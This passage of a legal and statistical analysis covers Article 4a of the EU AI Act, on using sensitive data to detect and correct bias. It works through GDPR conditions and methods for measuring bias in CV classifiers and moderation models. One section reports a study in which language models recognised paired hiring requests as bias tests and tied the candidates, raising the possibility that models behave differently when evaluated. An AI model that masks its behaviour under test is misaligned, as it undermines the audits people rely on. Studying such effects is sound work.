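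The safer method is to leave the data with the vendor. The auditor writes a program, the vendor's staff run it, and the auditor receives only totals for each group. Totals can still reveal too much when a group is small. If a table shows that the only Roma applicant from a certain town failed, anyone who knows the applicant learns their ethnicity and their result. The auditor must also trust that the vendor ran the program on the right data, which makes the audit less independent.

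Condition (d) also affects vendors and their customers. Van Bekkum gives the example of a Greek provider whose recruitment software is used by a Dutch employer. The meaning of ethnicity varies between countries, so the provider needs information from the Netherlands to find bias there. Article 4a now allows the employer to run its own test, but it may not send its applicants' ethnic data to Greece. The employer can send the totals instead, or the provider can supply a testing tool for the employer to run. Van Bekkum thinks a provider may still receive data, at least in anonymised form, from bodies that collected them lawfully, such as national statistics offices.

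A vendor whose classifier is a prompt to another company's language model can keep the group labels to itself, but it has to send that company the test CVs, some of which reveal religion or illness. If the vendor relies on Article 4a to use those CVs, sending them may breach condition (d). The vendor could avoid this risk by removing the sensitive passages first or running a model on its own machines, although either change may make the test less realistic.

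### Condition (e): deletion after correction

A developer must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The developer can only confirm a correction by testing again, so it seems reasonable to treat the bias as corrected only after a successful retest. If the first test finds no bias, the retention period determines when to delete the data.

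The condition causes more trouble when the system changes. Suppose a vendor corrects its classifier in March and deletes the data on its applicants' ethnicity. In September it releases a new version, or the company that supplies its language model updates the model. The vendor has to test again, but it no longer knows who belongs to which group. It must ask the same people again or find new ones, so a rule meant to limit sensitive data can lead to more of it being collected. If the vendor finds new people, a change in the gap between groups may come from the sample rather than the software.

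The vendor could set a retention period long enough for several planned tests, but it must delete the data earlier if it corrects a bias before then. A permanent test set with ethnic labels would be very hard to defend. Van Bekkum reads the old Article 10(5) as deliberately preventing providers from processing sensitive data throughout a system's life, and Article 4a keeps its wording on deletion. Yet Article 72 will require providers to monitor the performance of high-risk systems for as long as customers use them. Providers will have to do much of their monitoring for ethnic bias with other data or with occasional fresh samples.

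A developer may keep results that no longer identify anyone, such as the number of people in each group who passed. It can also keep the corrected model and any synthetic data that are truly anonymous. If a rejected applicant sues two years later, the developer can produce its figures but not the records it used to calculate them.

### Condition (f): written reasons

The GDPR requires controllers to keep records of how they process personal data. Under condition (f), these records must also include the reasons why using sensitive data was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and why other data would not have achieved the same. An explanation such as "We need ethnic data to ensure fairness" is not useful, because it would fit any project. It would be better for a vendor to write that it suspected bias against second-language writers, that a test with altered CVs gave unclear results,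 and that by its calculation it needed 400 people from each group.

Article 4a gives applicants no right to read these records, so the reasons may go untested unless an authority asks to see the records.

### Paragraph 2: deployers and systems that are not high-risk

The second paragraph of Article 4a extends the permission, with the same six conditions, to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. An employer may now test the CV classifier it bought, and a platform may check whether its moderation tool deletes more harmless posts in one dialect than in another. The dating app would also have a legal route, provided it can show that using the data is strictly necessary.

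In the preamble to the AI Omnibus, the European Union justifies including deployers by saying that their own actions can cause bias. An employer might set a pass mark that excludes most minority applicants, even if the vendor's data were balanced.

The second paragraph is worded more broadly than the first in one respect. The first allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias "in accordance with" Article 10(2)(f) and (g), which concern training, validation and testing data. The second does not mention those datasets. An employer could therefore rely on it to compare the results of a classifier in daily use, while the vendor, who understands the software best, has a clear permission only for its development data. The legislators probably did not intend this, since they describe the change as an extension of the old exception, subject to the same limits.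 A court might bring the two paragraphs into line by narrowing the second or reading the first generously.

Not every sensitive characteristic is relevant to every system. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that the legislators wanted companies to process data on trade union membership to remove every possible unfairness, except in very specific employment contexts. A CV classifier that marks down former union representatives might be such a case, because it could harm the freedom to join a union, which the EU Charter protects. That argument would be harder to make for a film recommendation service.

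The second paragraph permits companies to use sensitive data to test for bias but does not require it, so a company may decide not to test. That has some appeal, since a test costs money, creates a security risk and may produce evidence that the company discriminates. Equality law still applies to a company that does not test.

### Is Article 4a itself an exception to the GDPR?

Article 9(2)(g) of the GDPR allows sensitive data to be processed for reasons of substantial public interest if EU or national law provides a basis for it. On one view, Article 4a of the AI Act provides that basis, so a developer that meets its conditions needs no other Article 9 exception. On the other view, Article 4a only adds conditions for developers that already have an exception, such as explicit consent.

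The second view has some support in the text. Article 4a applies "in addition to" the GDPR, and Article 2(7) of the AI Act states that the Act does not affect the GDPR. Recitals that describe Article 4a more generously cannot change its provisions.

But the first view is much stronger. According to Recital 70 of the AI Act, reproduced on DATUREX's *Recital 70* page, providers should "be able to process also special categories of personal data" in order to correct bias. The EDPB and EDPS note that the recital ties this permission to the public-interest exception in Article 9(2)(g). The preamble to the Omnibus likewise describes a legal basis "authorising" providers to use such data, and presents the safeguards as a way of complying with Article 9(2)(g). Article 2(7) also leaves the GDPR unaffected only "without prejudice to" Article 4a, wording that would be odd if Article 4a changed nothing.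 And if Article 4a only added conditions, it would make bias testing harder, contrary to its purpose.

Van Bekkum agrees, but adds that, strictly speaking, the AI Act implements an exception that the GDPR already contains. He still calls the AI Act's provision an exception because Article 9(2)(g) would have no effect for providers without it. A law under Article 9(2)(g) must be proportionate, respect the essence of the right to data protection and contain suitable safeguards, so a court could test Article 4a against those requirements. The second paragraph of Article 4a is more open to such a challenge because it covers every AI system and does not say how serious the bias must be.

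It is less clear whether a provider with valid explicit consent must also meet the six conditions. Article 4a says that providers "may" use the data it covers, and the GDPR's other exceptions remain available. But Article 10(1) requires the datasets of high-risk systems to meet the criteria "in Article 4a(1)", with no exemption for data from people who consented. A provider of a high-risk system would be wise to meet all six conditions even if it has consent.

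The EDPB and EDPS also conclude that data protection authorities are primarily responsible for checking how companies use sensitive data under Article 4a. The EDPB and the Commission are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act interact. According to *A view from Brussels* (Roccia, 2026), these will cover bias detection and could be final by the end of the year.

### Which Article 6 basis remains necessary

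Even when the ban in Article 9 of the GDPR is lifted, processing sensitive data still requires a legal basis under Article 6. The official wording can be confusing because the preamble to the Omnibus calls Article 4a a "legal basis", a term data protection lawyers normally reserve for Article 6. The Slovenian regulator AKOS also uses the term this way in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

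Van Bekkum considers legal obligation the most plausible legal basis for providers of high-risk systems, because Article 10 will require them to look for bias. That duty does not apply yet, and it never applies to anyone who relies on the second paragraph, which expressly creates no obligation. In both cases, private companies will usually have to rely on legitimate interests, and public authorities on their public task.

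| Who tests | Paragraph of Article 4a | Likely Article 6 basis |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system, before the Article 10 duty applies | 1 | Legitimate interests, or public task for an authority |
| Provider of a high-risk system, once the duty applies | 1 | Legal obligation |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | 2 | Legitimate interests, or public task for an authority |
| Provider or deployer of another AI system or model | 2 | Legitimate interests, or public task for an authority |

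Preventing discrimination is a legitimate interest, but a company that relies on it must tell people about the processing and give them a chance to object. Van Bekkum warns that objections can make the data unrepresentative. Suppose a classifier passes 12 of 100 minority applicants, and 40 of those it rejected object to the use of their data. The company then calculates a pass rate of 12 out of 60, or 20%. If few majority applicants object and their rate stays at 32%, the gap appears to shrink from 20 percentage points to 12.

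The right to object does not apply when the legal basis for processing the data is a legal obligation. From December 2027, the provider of a CV classifier will therefore be in a stronger position than the employer that uses it. Even then, Article 4a does not require applicants to reveal their ethnic origin, and they can leave the question blank.

### New collection or only reuse?

Article 4a allows developers to "process" sensitive data, and the GDPR's definition of processing includes collecting. A vendor may therefore ask applicants for their ethnic origin to test its classifier. Van Bekkum also describes the exception as allowing providers to collect data. By contrast, the proposed Article 9(2)(k) of the GDPR covers only sensitive data that a developer tried to avoid collecting.

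Limiting the Article 4a exception to the reuse of existing data would make it of little help, because few companies hold records of ethnicity. The argument for such a limit is that the article is meant for exceptional use, and that creating a new ethnic register is more intrusive than reusing existing records. But the strict necessity requirement already addresses this concern, since a vendor that holds suitable data would find it hard to justify collecting more.

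Under the GDPR, an organisation that collected data for one purpose may not reuse them for an incompatible one. An employer that recorded disabilities to arrange sign-language interpreters would have to show that a bias test is compatible with that purpose, or find a separate justification. The records may also be incomplete, because applicants who did not need an interpreter had no reason to mention a disability.

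A third possibility is to guess ethnic origin, for example from surnames. Guessing is also processing, so Article 4a could cover it, but the GDPR requires accurate data. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a discrimination case, the Court of Justice held that a single criterion cannot determine someone's ethnic origin, which depends on several objective and subjective factors. Scholars disagree on whether people should define their own ethnicity or whether researchers should apply fixed criteria. Van Bekkum knows of no established best practice and considers both approaches compatible with human rights.

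### When each paragraph began to apply

Both paragraphs of Article 4a took effect in the summer of 2026, but the texts give dates a few days apart. The Omnibus, which inserted the article, entered into force on 27 July. It placed the article in Chapter I of the AI Act, and under Article 113 that chapter applies from 2 February 2025, with listed exceptions. Since Article 4a didn't exist in 2025, no one could rely on it before 27 July 2026.

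The preamble of the Omnibus, however, states that Article 4a should apply from the AI Act's "entry into application". This seems to mean the general application date of 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus left unchanged (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). The difference matters only for tests between 27 July and 1 August. The earlier date is the better answer because Article 113 is binding and the preamble is not.

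The first paragraph of Article 4a refers to bias detection under Article 10(2), which does not apply to CV classifiers until December 2027. Providers need not wait until then because, according to the preamble, Article 4a applies early so that they can test lawfully "in preparation for compliance". Article 4a does not cover tests before July 2026, so a vendor that used ethnic data in 2025 without explicit consent or another exception cannot rely on it.

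### The case for the exception

Without knowing who belongs to an ethnic minority, a vendor can't tell which features of a CV are proxies for ethnic origin, or whether its corrections have reduced bias. A ban on ethnic data may therefore protect a few hundred people from having their data used in a bias test, while hundreds of thousands of applicants receive biased scores. Those applicants seldom find out, because each sees only their own rejection.

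Opponents reply that a company may be able to detect a bias without being able to remove it. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius list this among the main arguments against an exception, since the technology for building non-discriminatory AI is still at an early stage and sensitive data do not guarantee success. This is a good reason to be modest about what testing can achieve, but it only weakly supports a ban on testing, because a company that finds a bias it can't correct can still withdraw the system, restrict its use or have people read the affected applications.

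### The case against it

Storing sensitive data is risky even if the company means well. A leaked list of applicants' religions or sexual orientations can expose them to harassment, and nobody can make the information secret again. The two scholars add that storage alone can threaten privacy and lead to stigma. The conditions on security, access and deletion reduce these risks but do not remove them, which is a good reason to test with samples instead of labelling every applicant.

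Organisations could also abuse the exception. A platform might claim to be testing for bias when it mainly wants its users' ethnic origin for advertising. Article 4a forbids this, because it covers only bias detection and correction and requires technical limits on reuse. But enforcement depends on someone noticing the abuse, and condition (d) keeps most outsiders from accessing the data. Enforcement therefore falls largely to data protection authorities, which can demand the records and inspect how the company used the data.

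Members of minorities may have particular reasons for mistrust. In the occupied Netherlands during the Second World War, population registers that recorded religion helped the Germans find and deport Jews. More recently, the Dutch tax administration used nationality as an indicator to select childcare benefit claims for extra checks. People who know this history may doubt that a promise to use their data only for their benefit will last. If they refuse to answer, the test will be least reliable for the groups it is meant to protect.

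Article 4a does not address this directly. A trusted community organisation might persuade more people to take part, but it cannot hold the data for the vendor if condition (d) excludes every outside party. Reading the condition to allow such an organisation to act as a processor would probably protect people better than reading it literally, because the vendor would then never need to see who belongs to which group.

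These objections justify strict conditions, but they do not outweigh the case for checking software for bias when it helps decide who gets a job, a benefit or a permit. They are stronger for a program that recommends running shoes, because a file on the ethnic origin of a shop's customers could do much more harm than a poor recommendation.

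## Measuring bias in a text classifier

Article 4a of the AI Act lets a vendor use data on applicants' ethnic origin only if other data would not be enough to find and correct a bias. Whether other data would be enough depends on the kind of bias and on how precisely the vendor has to measure it.

### Selection rates and error rates

Suppose a CV classifier has sorted 2,000 applications, and the vendor knows each applicant's ethnic group. To check the results, an experienced recruiter has read every CV and found 30% of each group suitable for the job.

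| Measure | Formula | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Shortlisted ÷ all applicants | 540 ÷ 1,800 = 30% | 42 ÷ 200 = 21% |
| False negative rate | Suitable but rejected ÷ all suitable | 108 ÷ 540 = 20% | 24 ÷ 60 = 40% |
| False positive rate | Unsuitable but shortlisted ÷ all unsuitable | 108 ÷ 1,260 = 8.6% | 6 ÷ 140 = 4.3% |

The selection-rate difference is 30% − 21% = 9 percentage points, so for every 100 applicants from each group, nine fewer minority applicants are shortlisted. The selection-rate ratio is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70, so a minority applicant's chance of being shortlisted is 30% lower than a majority applicant's. The ratio is more informative when few people pass. If the rates were 3% and 2.1%, the difference would be only 0.9 percentage points, but the ratio would still be 0.70.

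The false negative rate measures how often the classifier harms suitable applicants by rejecting them. Here, that rate is twice as high for minority applicants as for majority applicants. The false positive rate measures how often the classifier gives unsuitable applicants a place they don't deserve, and it is twice as high for majority applicants.

In content moderation, a "positive" is a post that the classifier flags as hateful. A false positive silences someone who wrote nothing wrong, and a false negative leaves abuse online.

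Selection rates and error rates are both relevant under EU equality law. In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court of Justice compared selection rates, the shares of men and women who met a condition. Error rates matter more for the employer's justification, because a classifier that rejects 40% of suitable minority applicants is a poor way to find suitable people.

Error rates depend on the labels they are measured against. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2022 study of people who label posts for training data. Those with stronger racist beliefs were less likely to label hostile language about Black people as toxic, and more likely to label African American English as toxic. A classifier that copied their labels perfectly would have error rates of zero for every group. Selection rates don't depend on such labels, but they can't show whether a gap between groups has a good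 explanation. Ferrara adds that equal selection rates can hide two biases that cancel out, for example if a model favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another.

### How many group labels are strictly necessary?

The 9-point gap is an estimate, because another 2,000 applicants would give a slightly different figure. With selection rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the usual 95% interval for the gap is:

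(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

For 540 of 1,800 and 42 of 200, the interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 15 percentage points, so the vendor can be fairly confident that the gap is real but not that it is large.

Now suppose there are only 40 minority applicants and the classifier shortlists 8 of them (20%). The estimated gap grows to 10 points, but the confidence interval runs from about −3 to 23, so the classifier may heavily disadvantage the minority or slightly favour it. If the true shortlisting rates are 30% for the majority and 21% for the minority, a test with 40 minority applicants has about a 28% chance of detecting the gap, compared with 83% with 200.

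Strict necessity is a reason to avoid samples that are too small as well as too large. A vendor that asks 40 people for their ethnic origin intrudes on their privacy and will probably learn nothing. It would do better to wait until it can ask enough people, or to use another method.

To narrow the interval from ±6 points to ±3, the vendor would need labels for about 1,400 minority applicants instead of 200. It does not need the additional 1,200 labels if it would correct the classifier whether the gap was 3 points or 15.

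The vendor also needs far fewer labels for the majority group than it might expect, because most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. With 400 majority applicants instead of 1,800, and the same selection rates, the interval would be about 2 to 16 points. The vendor may have to ask everyone, since it does not know in advance who belongs to which group, but it could delete 1,400 of the majority's answers straight away and lose almost no precision.

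Estimating false negative rates takes a larger sample than estimating selection rates, because only suitable applicants count towards them. The gap in false negative rates is 20 points, but only 60 minority applicants were suitable, so the confidence interval runs from about 7 to 33 points.

The formula becomes unreliable in very small groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), part of Ferrara's thesis, uses a test of this kind for large groups and a Bayesian calculation for small ones, which gives a range of plausible gaps without assuming a large sample. Still, no method can reveal much about a group of ten people. Ferrara describes a "no-power zone" in which the data cannot show unfairness even if it exists. A vendor whose sample would fall in that zone would struggle to argue that the data is strictly necessary.

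### Asking people or guessing

Condition (a) in the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* rules out using sensitive data only if a substitute would be effective. The table compares the main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it detects | What it misses | Does it make sensitive data unnecessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group labels that people report themselves | Gaps in selection and error rates | People who do not answer, and small groups | No, these are sensitive data |
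| Labels guessed from names or dialect | Large gaps | Smaller gaps, and people the guess gets wrong | No, a guess about ethnic origin is sensitive too |
| Paired texts that differ in one identity term | Reactions to that term | Proxies that the tester left unchanged | Yes, for reactions to that term |
| Synthetic documents | Problems the tester thought to include | Unexpected features of real texts | Only if they resemble real texts closely enough |
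| Anonymised statistics | Groups missing from the data | Usually, who passed and who failed | Rarely |
| Labels held by an intermediary or under encryption | The same gaps as self-reported labels | The same people and groups | No, but they make the test less intrusive |

Self-reported labels are the most direct evidence, but applicants must be willing to provide them. A vendor that asks for them should rely on Article 4a rather than consent. Van Bekkum suggests labelling only a subsample.

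Guessing applicants' groups from their names avoids asking anyone, but errors in the guesses usually make the gap look smaller. Suppose a program correctly labels 80% of minority applicants and wrongly labels 5% of majority applicants as minority. The group labelled "minority" will then contain 160 minority and 90 majority applicants. If the program's errors are unrelated to the classifier's decisions, the selection rate is about 24% for this group and about 30% for everyone else. The measured gap shrinks from 9 percentage points to less than 6, and the interval now includes zero.

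The mistakes may also make the gap look larger than it is for the minority as a whole. If the classifier penalises foreign-sounding names, a name-based program will find the minority applicants who are penalised most and miss those with majority names. The vendor needs some true labels to know whether the mistakes overstate or understate the gap. Van Bekkum similarly notes that when a method generates group labels from proxies, someone has to check whether those labels are right.

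To measure dialect bias, a vendor can sometimes label the text as standard or non-standard and compare the scores directly, without guessing which group the writer belongs to. This measures a language bias, which may be what the vendor wants to correct. A dialect label is less intrusive than an ethnic category, but it may still reveal ethnic origin when attached to a named applicant.

### CVs that differ only in identity

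In a paired test, the tester submits a document twice, changing only a name, a pronoun or another sign of identity. Any consistent difference in the results comes from that change. If the people in the documents are invented, the test uses no personal data.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles for real American job advertisements. The profiles in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans. The models answered "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a telephone interview.

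Only pairs with different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, chose only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. The 13 newer models showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3 points in favour of Black names. Most of them also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

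A classifier that favours minority applicants can still break EU law, because the equality directives also protect members of the majority. Bias can also change between model versions, so a vendor that tested its classifier with one language model can't assume that the result still holds after switching to the next one.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found even less evidence of bias. They sent 40,726 requests to five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. For shortlisting, the estimated gap was 0.2 points, and the interval excluded gaps much larger than half a point.

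Their study also shows a weakness in simple paired tests. When the models had to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, they tied them every time. Asked in an open question what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of these cases. The ties alone do not prove that the models were hiding a preference, because they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. But a test that always ends in a tie cannot show a vendor whether a model is biased. Vohra and Ravikiran got usable rankings by also varying the quality of the applications, while keeping their overall quality equal across groups. The models then rarely described the request as a bias test.

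The order of the applications affected the ranking as much as any name did. The application listed first gained about 0.11 places, so a vendor should shuffle the order before comparing groups.

A test can also miss bias because its instructions are too simple. Earlier tests with simple instructions had suggested that asking the model to avoid bias was enough. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added company names, descriptions of workplace culture and a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates to the instructions, and differences in interview rates rose to as much as 12%. A vendor should therefore test the exact instructions its customers will use.

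### Identity is more than a name

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) changed several signs of identity at once. They took 2,484 CVs from a public dataset and made 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. The versions had the same qualifications but different names, pronouns, memberships and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models, most of them older, then estimated a salary, suggested jobs and wrote a short assessment for each version.

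Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 1% to 2.8%. This is compatible with the preference for women that Gao and colleagues found, because a model can invite women more often and still assign them lower salaries. A vendor whose product does both tasks has to test each one for bias.

Where the name, title and pronouns had a measurable effect, they explained roughly a third to three fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptive words explained the rest. A test that swaps only the names would therefore miss much of the gap. However, a language model generated the lists of descriptive words, and Keita and colleagues did not check them with human readers, so real CVs may show a weaker contrast.

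Different signals of the same identity can lead to opposite conclusions about bias. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three language models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and legal problems. They used a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement to signal whether the user was Black or White. For some models and tasks, the responses suggested an advantage for Black users with one signal and a disadvantage with another.

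The team also measured how similarly the signals changed a model's answers, on a scale where 1 means identical patterns. Different lists of Black names scored about 0.99 against each other, but dialect scored about 0.49 against the other signals. A test that finds no name bias in a CV classifier is therefore weak evidence that the classifier treats dialect or second-language writing fairly.

Paired tests thus limit what a vendor may collect under Article 4a, but they do not make the article redundant. A vendor can use invented applicants to test whether a classifier reacts to Turkish names, and does not need data on anyone's ethnic origin for that test. To build pairs that test whether the classifier marks down Turkish applicants through their schools, career gaps or phrasing, the vendor would have to know all the relevant differences in advance.

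### Who is written about and who is writing

Moderation software can be biased against the people a post is about or against the people who wrote it. A platform can use invented sentences to test for the first kind of bias, so it does not need its users' sensitive data for that test.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran such a test on four language models. They used 421 sentence templates and filled in each one with seven groups in turn, including women, Muslims and disabled people. All four models had an average accuracy above 95% across hateful and harmless texts, but two of them missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about the other groups. Their false negative rates for women were 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points higher than the average for the other six groups.

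The models' explanations suggest a reason for these gaps. When a sentence attacked people "like you", one model treated it as an insult to an individual if it was about women, but as abuse of a group if it was about trans people. The model with the largest gap missed abuse of women in 30 templates, and its explanations showed this kind of contrast in 22 of them. A model's explanation may not reflect the real cause of its decision, but it gives a developer something specific to investigate.

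When Wang and Song compared identical sentences across groups, the gaps in false positives mostly disappeared. Much of the apparent bias came from sentences with reclaimed slurs, which the full benchmark includes only for the groups that have reclaimed them. A raw comparison between groups would not have separated the difficulty of the texts from the behaviour of the classifier.

Older moderation tools still wrongly flag many harmless texts. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports a new run of a benchmark of machine-generated texts, in which Google's Perspective tool correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones. One of the texts that detectors wrongly flagged began "Gay people are awesome". Of Perspective's flags for this group, 85% were wrong. The false positive rate would instead be 508 divided by the number of harmless texts about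 gay people in the test.

Bias against writers is harder to test without information about them. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used toxicity model scored texts in African-American English 1.8 times as high on average as texts in standard American English. This gap may partly reflect differences in what people wrote about. A higher score leads to a deleted post only if it exceeds the platform's threshold for removing content.

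In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that a classifier can learn to treat an identity term as a sign of toxicity if the term appears too often in abusive training examples. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were written in African American English. Human labellers were less likely to call the tweets offensive if they knew the writer's likely dialect. In the same year, De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in *Bias in Bios* that when classifiers predicted people's occupations from online biographies, their errors followed existing gender imbalances in those occupations, even after the researchers removed names and pronouns.

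### Synthetic documents and anonymised statistics

A language model can write thousands of CVs for a vendor in an afternoon, and the vendor can decide how many come from each group. Making the CVs realistic is difficult without a sample of real ones. If the model gives every minority applicant a stereotyped career, the test measures how the classifier treats stereotypes rather than real applicants.

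The classifier may also fail to detect the identity built into a test text. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group in a sample of their CVs. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time. If a classifier treats two groups the same, the vendor should check whether it could distinguish them. In the tests by Tonneau and colleagues, a language model translated the requests into African American English, and a native speaker reviewed the translations. A vendor could do the same for German or French as written by second-language speakers.

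A vendor can run a first test on synthetic CVs without real ethnic data, and correct any large gap between ethnic groups before asking anyone about their origin. If the vendor finds no gap, it still does not know how the classifier treats real applicants.

Anonymised statistics are enough to measure a classifier's bias only if they are broken down by group and result. A census may show that 10% of local jobseekers belong to a minority, which helps a vendor judge whether its test data include enough of them, but it does not show how many of them the classifier shortlisted. With a table broken down by group and result, the vendor can calculate the selection-rate gap and its interval from just four numbers (540, 1,800, 42 and 200). If an employer can lawfully supply those numbers, the vendor would struggle to show that it needs the individual records.

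### Labels that the vendor never sees

A trusted body, such as a research institute, could collect data on applicants' ethnic origin and keep it from the vendor. The vendor would send the body a list of code numbers and results and get back only totals for each group. Van Bekkum mentions trusted third parties as a possible additional safeguard.

This arrangement fits condition (d) of Article 4a better than having the vendor collect the ethnic data and send them to the institute. Ruohonen concludes, for example, that developers who share sensitive data with overseas specialists in unbiased AI would breach the condition. If the institute collects the labels itself, the vendor has no ethnic data to transmit. However, the institute, like an outside auditor, would need its own exception to the GDPR's ban.

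A 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), bears on whether a vendor may share ethnic data under code numbers. The Single Resolution Board, the EU authority for failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the writers beforehand.

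According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on *EDPS v SRB* (2025), pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". They may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people concerned. The judgment concerns the data protection law for EU institutions, but Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) notes that the Court's findings apply equally to the GDPR.

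A vendor that sends an auditor coded ethnic labels may breach condition (d), even if the labels are not "personal data" for the auditor. In the same judgment, the Court held that the board had to tell people about the recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify them, because that duty is part of the relationship between the board and the people whose data it collected. Condition (d) similarly protects applicants against the company that holds their data, so a court could apply it because the labels are still personal data for the vendor. The Court has not decided this point, so it would be risky for a vendor to rely on the argument that the auditor receives no personal data.

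The argument is even weaker for whole CVs, which often identify their authors even when the name is missing. To let the auditor calculate selection rates, the vendor can send four totals and avoid the legal question almost entirely.

With encryption, even the intermediary need not see individual answers. In one method, secret sharing, each applicant's device splits the answer into two numbers, neither of which reveals the answer on its own. Suppose "yes, I belong to the minority" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. For a "yes", the device might send 738 to the vendor and 9,263 to the institute. These add up to 10,001, and subtracting 10,000 leaves 1. The next applicant's device chooses a different random number.

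The vendor and the institute each add up their numbers for everyone on the shortlist. When they combine the two sums and drop the multiples of 10,000, they get 42, the number of minority applicants on the shortlist, but neither learns who those applicants are. The method fails if the two share their individual numbers. It also cannot correct for false answers, and it produces only the totals they planned to calculate.

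Encrypted ethnic data are still ethnic data for anyone who can reasonably put the parts back together, so they do not count as "other data" under condition (a). But condition (b) requires state-of-the-art privacy measures, so a vendor that could easily use encryption will need a good reason to keep the data in readable form.

### Correcting the bias

If the bias comes from the training labels, a developer can give some examples more weight. A common method divides the number of examples expected for each combination of group and outcome, if the two were unrelated, by the actual number. Suppose the 2,000 applications become training data, with the shortlist as the label. The overall selection rate is 29.1%, so without a gap about 58 minority applicants would be shortlisted instead of 42. Each of the 42 gets a weight of 58.2 ÷ 42, or about 1.39.

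The developer needs group labels to calculate the weights, but the finished classifier can score new applicants without them. It applies the same rule to everyone, which makes reweighting easier to defend than separate pass marks. A majority applicant could still object that the developer took ethnic origin into account when building the rule. The objection is stronger if the weights force equal selection rates despite real differences in suitability than if they compensate for unfair labels in the training data.

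Reweighting doesn't help a vendor whose classifier is a prompt to another company's language model. Such a vendor may instead try to improve the prompt, with mixed results. Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic, and the gap for women remained. One model also missed more abuse of immigrants, whom the definition did not mention. After a correction, a developer should retest every group, including those for which earlier tests found no problem.

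Removing identity terms is simple and often worth doing for CVs, since a recruiter rarely needs an applicant's pronouns. But the remaining career details and descriptive words can still indicate identity. In content moderation, removing the terms can also remove information the classifier needs, because whether a sentence is hate speech may depend on whom it attacks. It is usually better to keep the terms and add harmless examples that contain them, so that the classifier stops treating the word "gay" as a sign of hate speech.

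Karvonen and Marks identified patterns in the language model's internal calculations that correspond to race and gender, and neutralised them. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5%, and usually below 1%, with little loss of performance. They found the patterns with a simple synthetic dataset, so a developer could make this correction without any applicant's sensitive data. However, the correction requires access to the model's internal workings, which a vendor lacks if it uses the model only through another company's interface. The experiment also provides little evidence about bias from schools or writing style.

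The most direct correction is to set a separate threshold for each group. The vendor could lower the pass mark for minority applicants until 60 of the 200 reach the shortlist, a selection rate of 30%. But this may be direct discrimination. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), a case about sex discrimination, the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to sufficiently qualified women ahead of better-qualified men. A vendor that automatically prefers lower-scoring applicants from one ethnic group would face a similar objection.

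The best argument for separate thresholds is that equal scores do not always mean equal suitability. If the classifier consistently gives suitable minority applicants lower scores than equally suitable majority applicants, a single pass mark treats comparable people differently. A lower pass mark for the minority would then correct a measurement error, and *Abrahamsson* would be less relevant. No settled case law accepts this argument for classifiers, and the error may not affect an individual applicant with a high score.

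Separate thresholds are also difficult under data protection law, because the employer must know every new applicant's ethnic origin for as long as it uses the classifier. A correction that depends on permanent ethnic records is hard to reconcile with the deletion rule in Article 4a. A vendor would usually do better to repair the score, or to choose a new threshold for all applicants and measure the gap again.

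## Automated decisions, impact assessments and record-keeping under both laws

An employer that sets a separate pass mark for each ethnic group must use each applicant's ethnic origin to decide whom to reject. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits most automated decisions of this kind, and the AI Act's rules on human oversight do not lift the ban. The two laws also overlap on explanations, impact assessments and record-keeping. One piece of work sometimes satisfies both, but a company may have to do similar work twice, or keep data under one law that it would normally delete under the other.

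### Decisions made only by software

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Rejecting a job application solely by automated means is such a decision. The Court of Justice treats the article as a ban, so it applies even if the applicant does not object.

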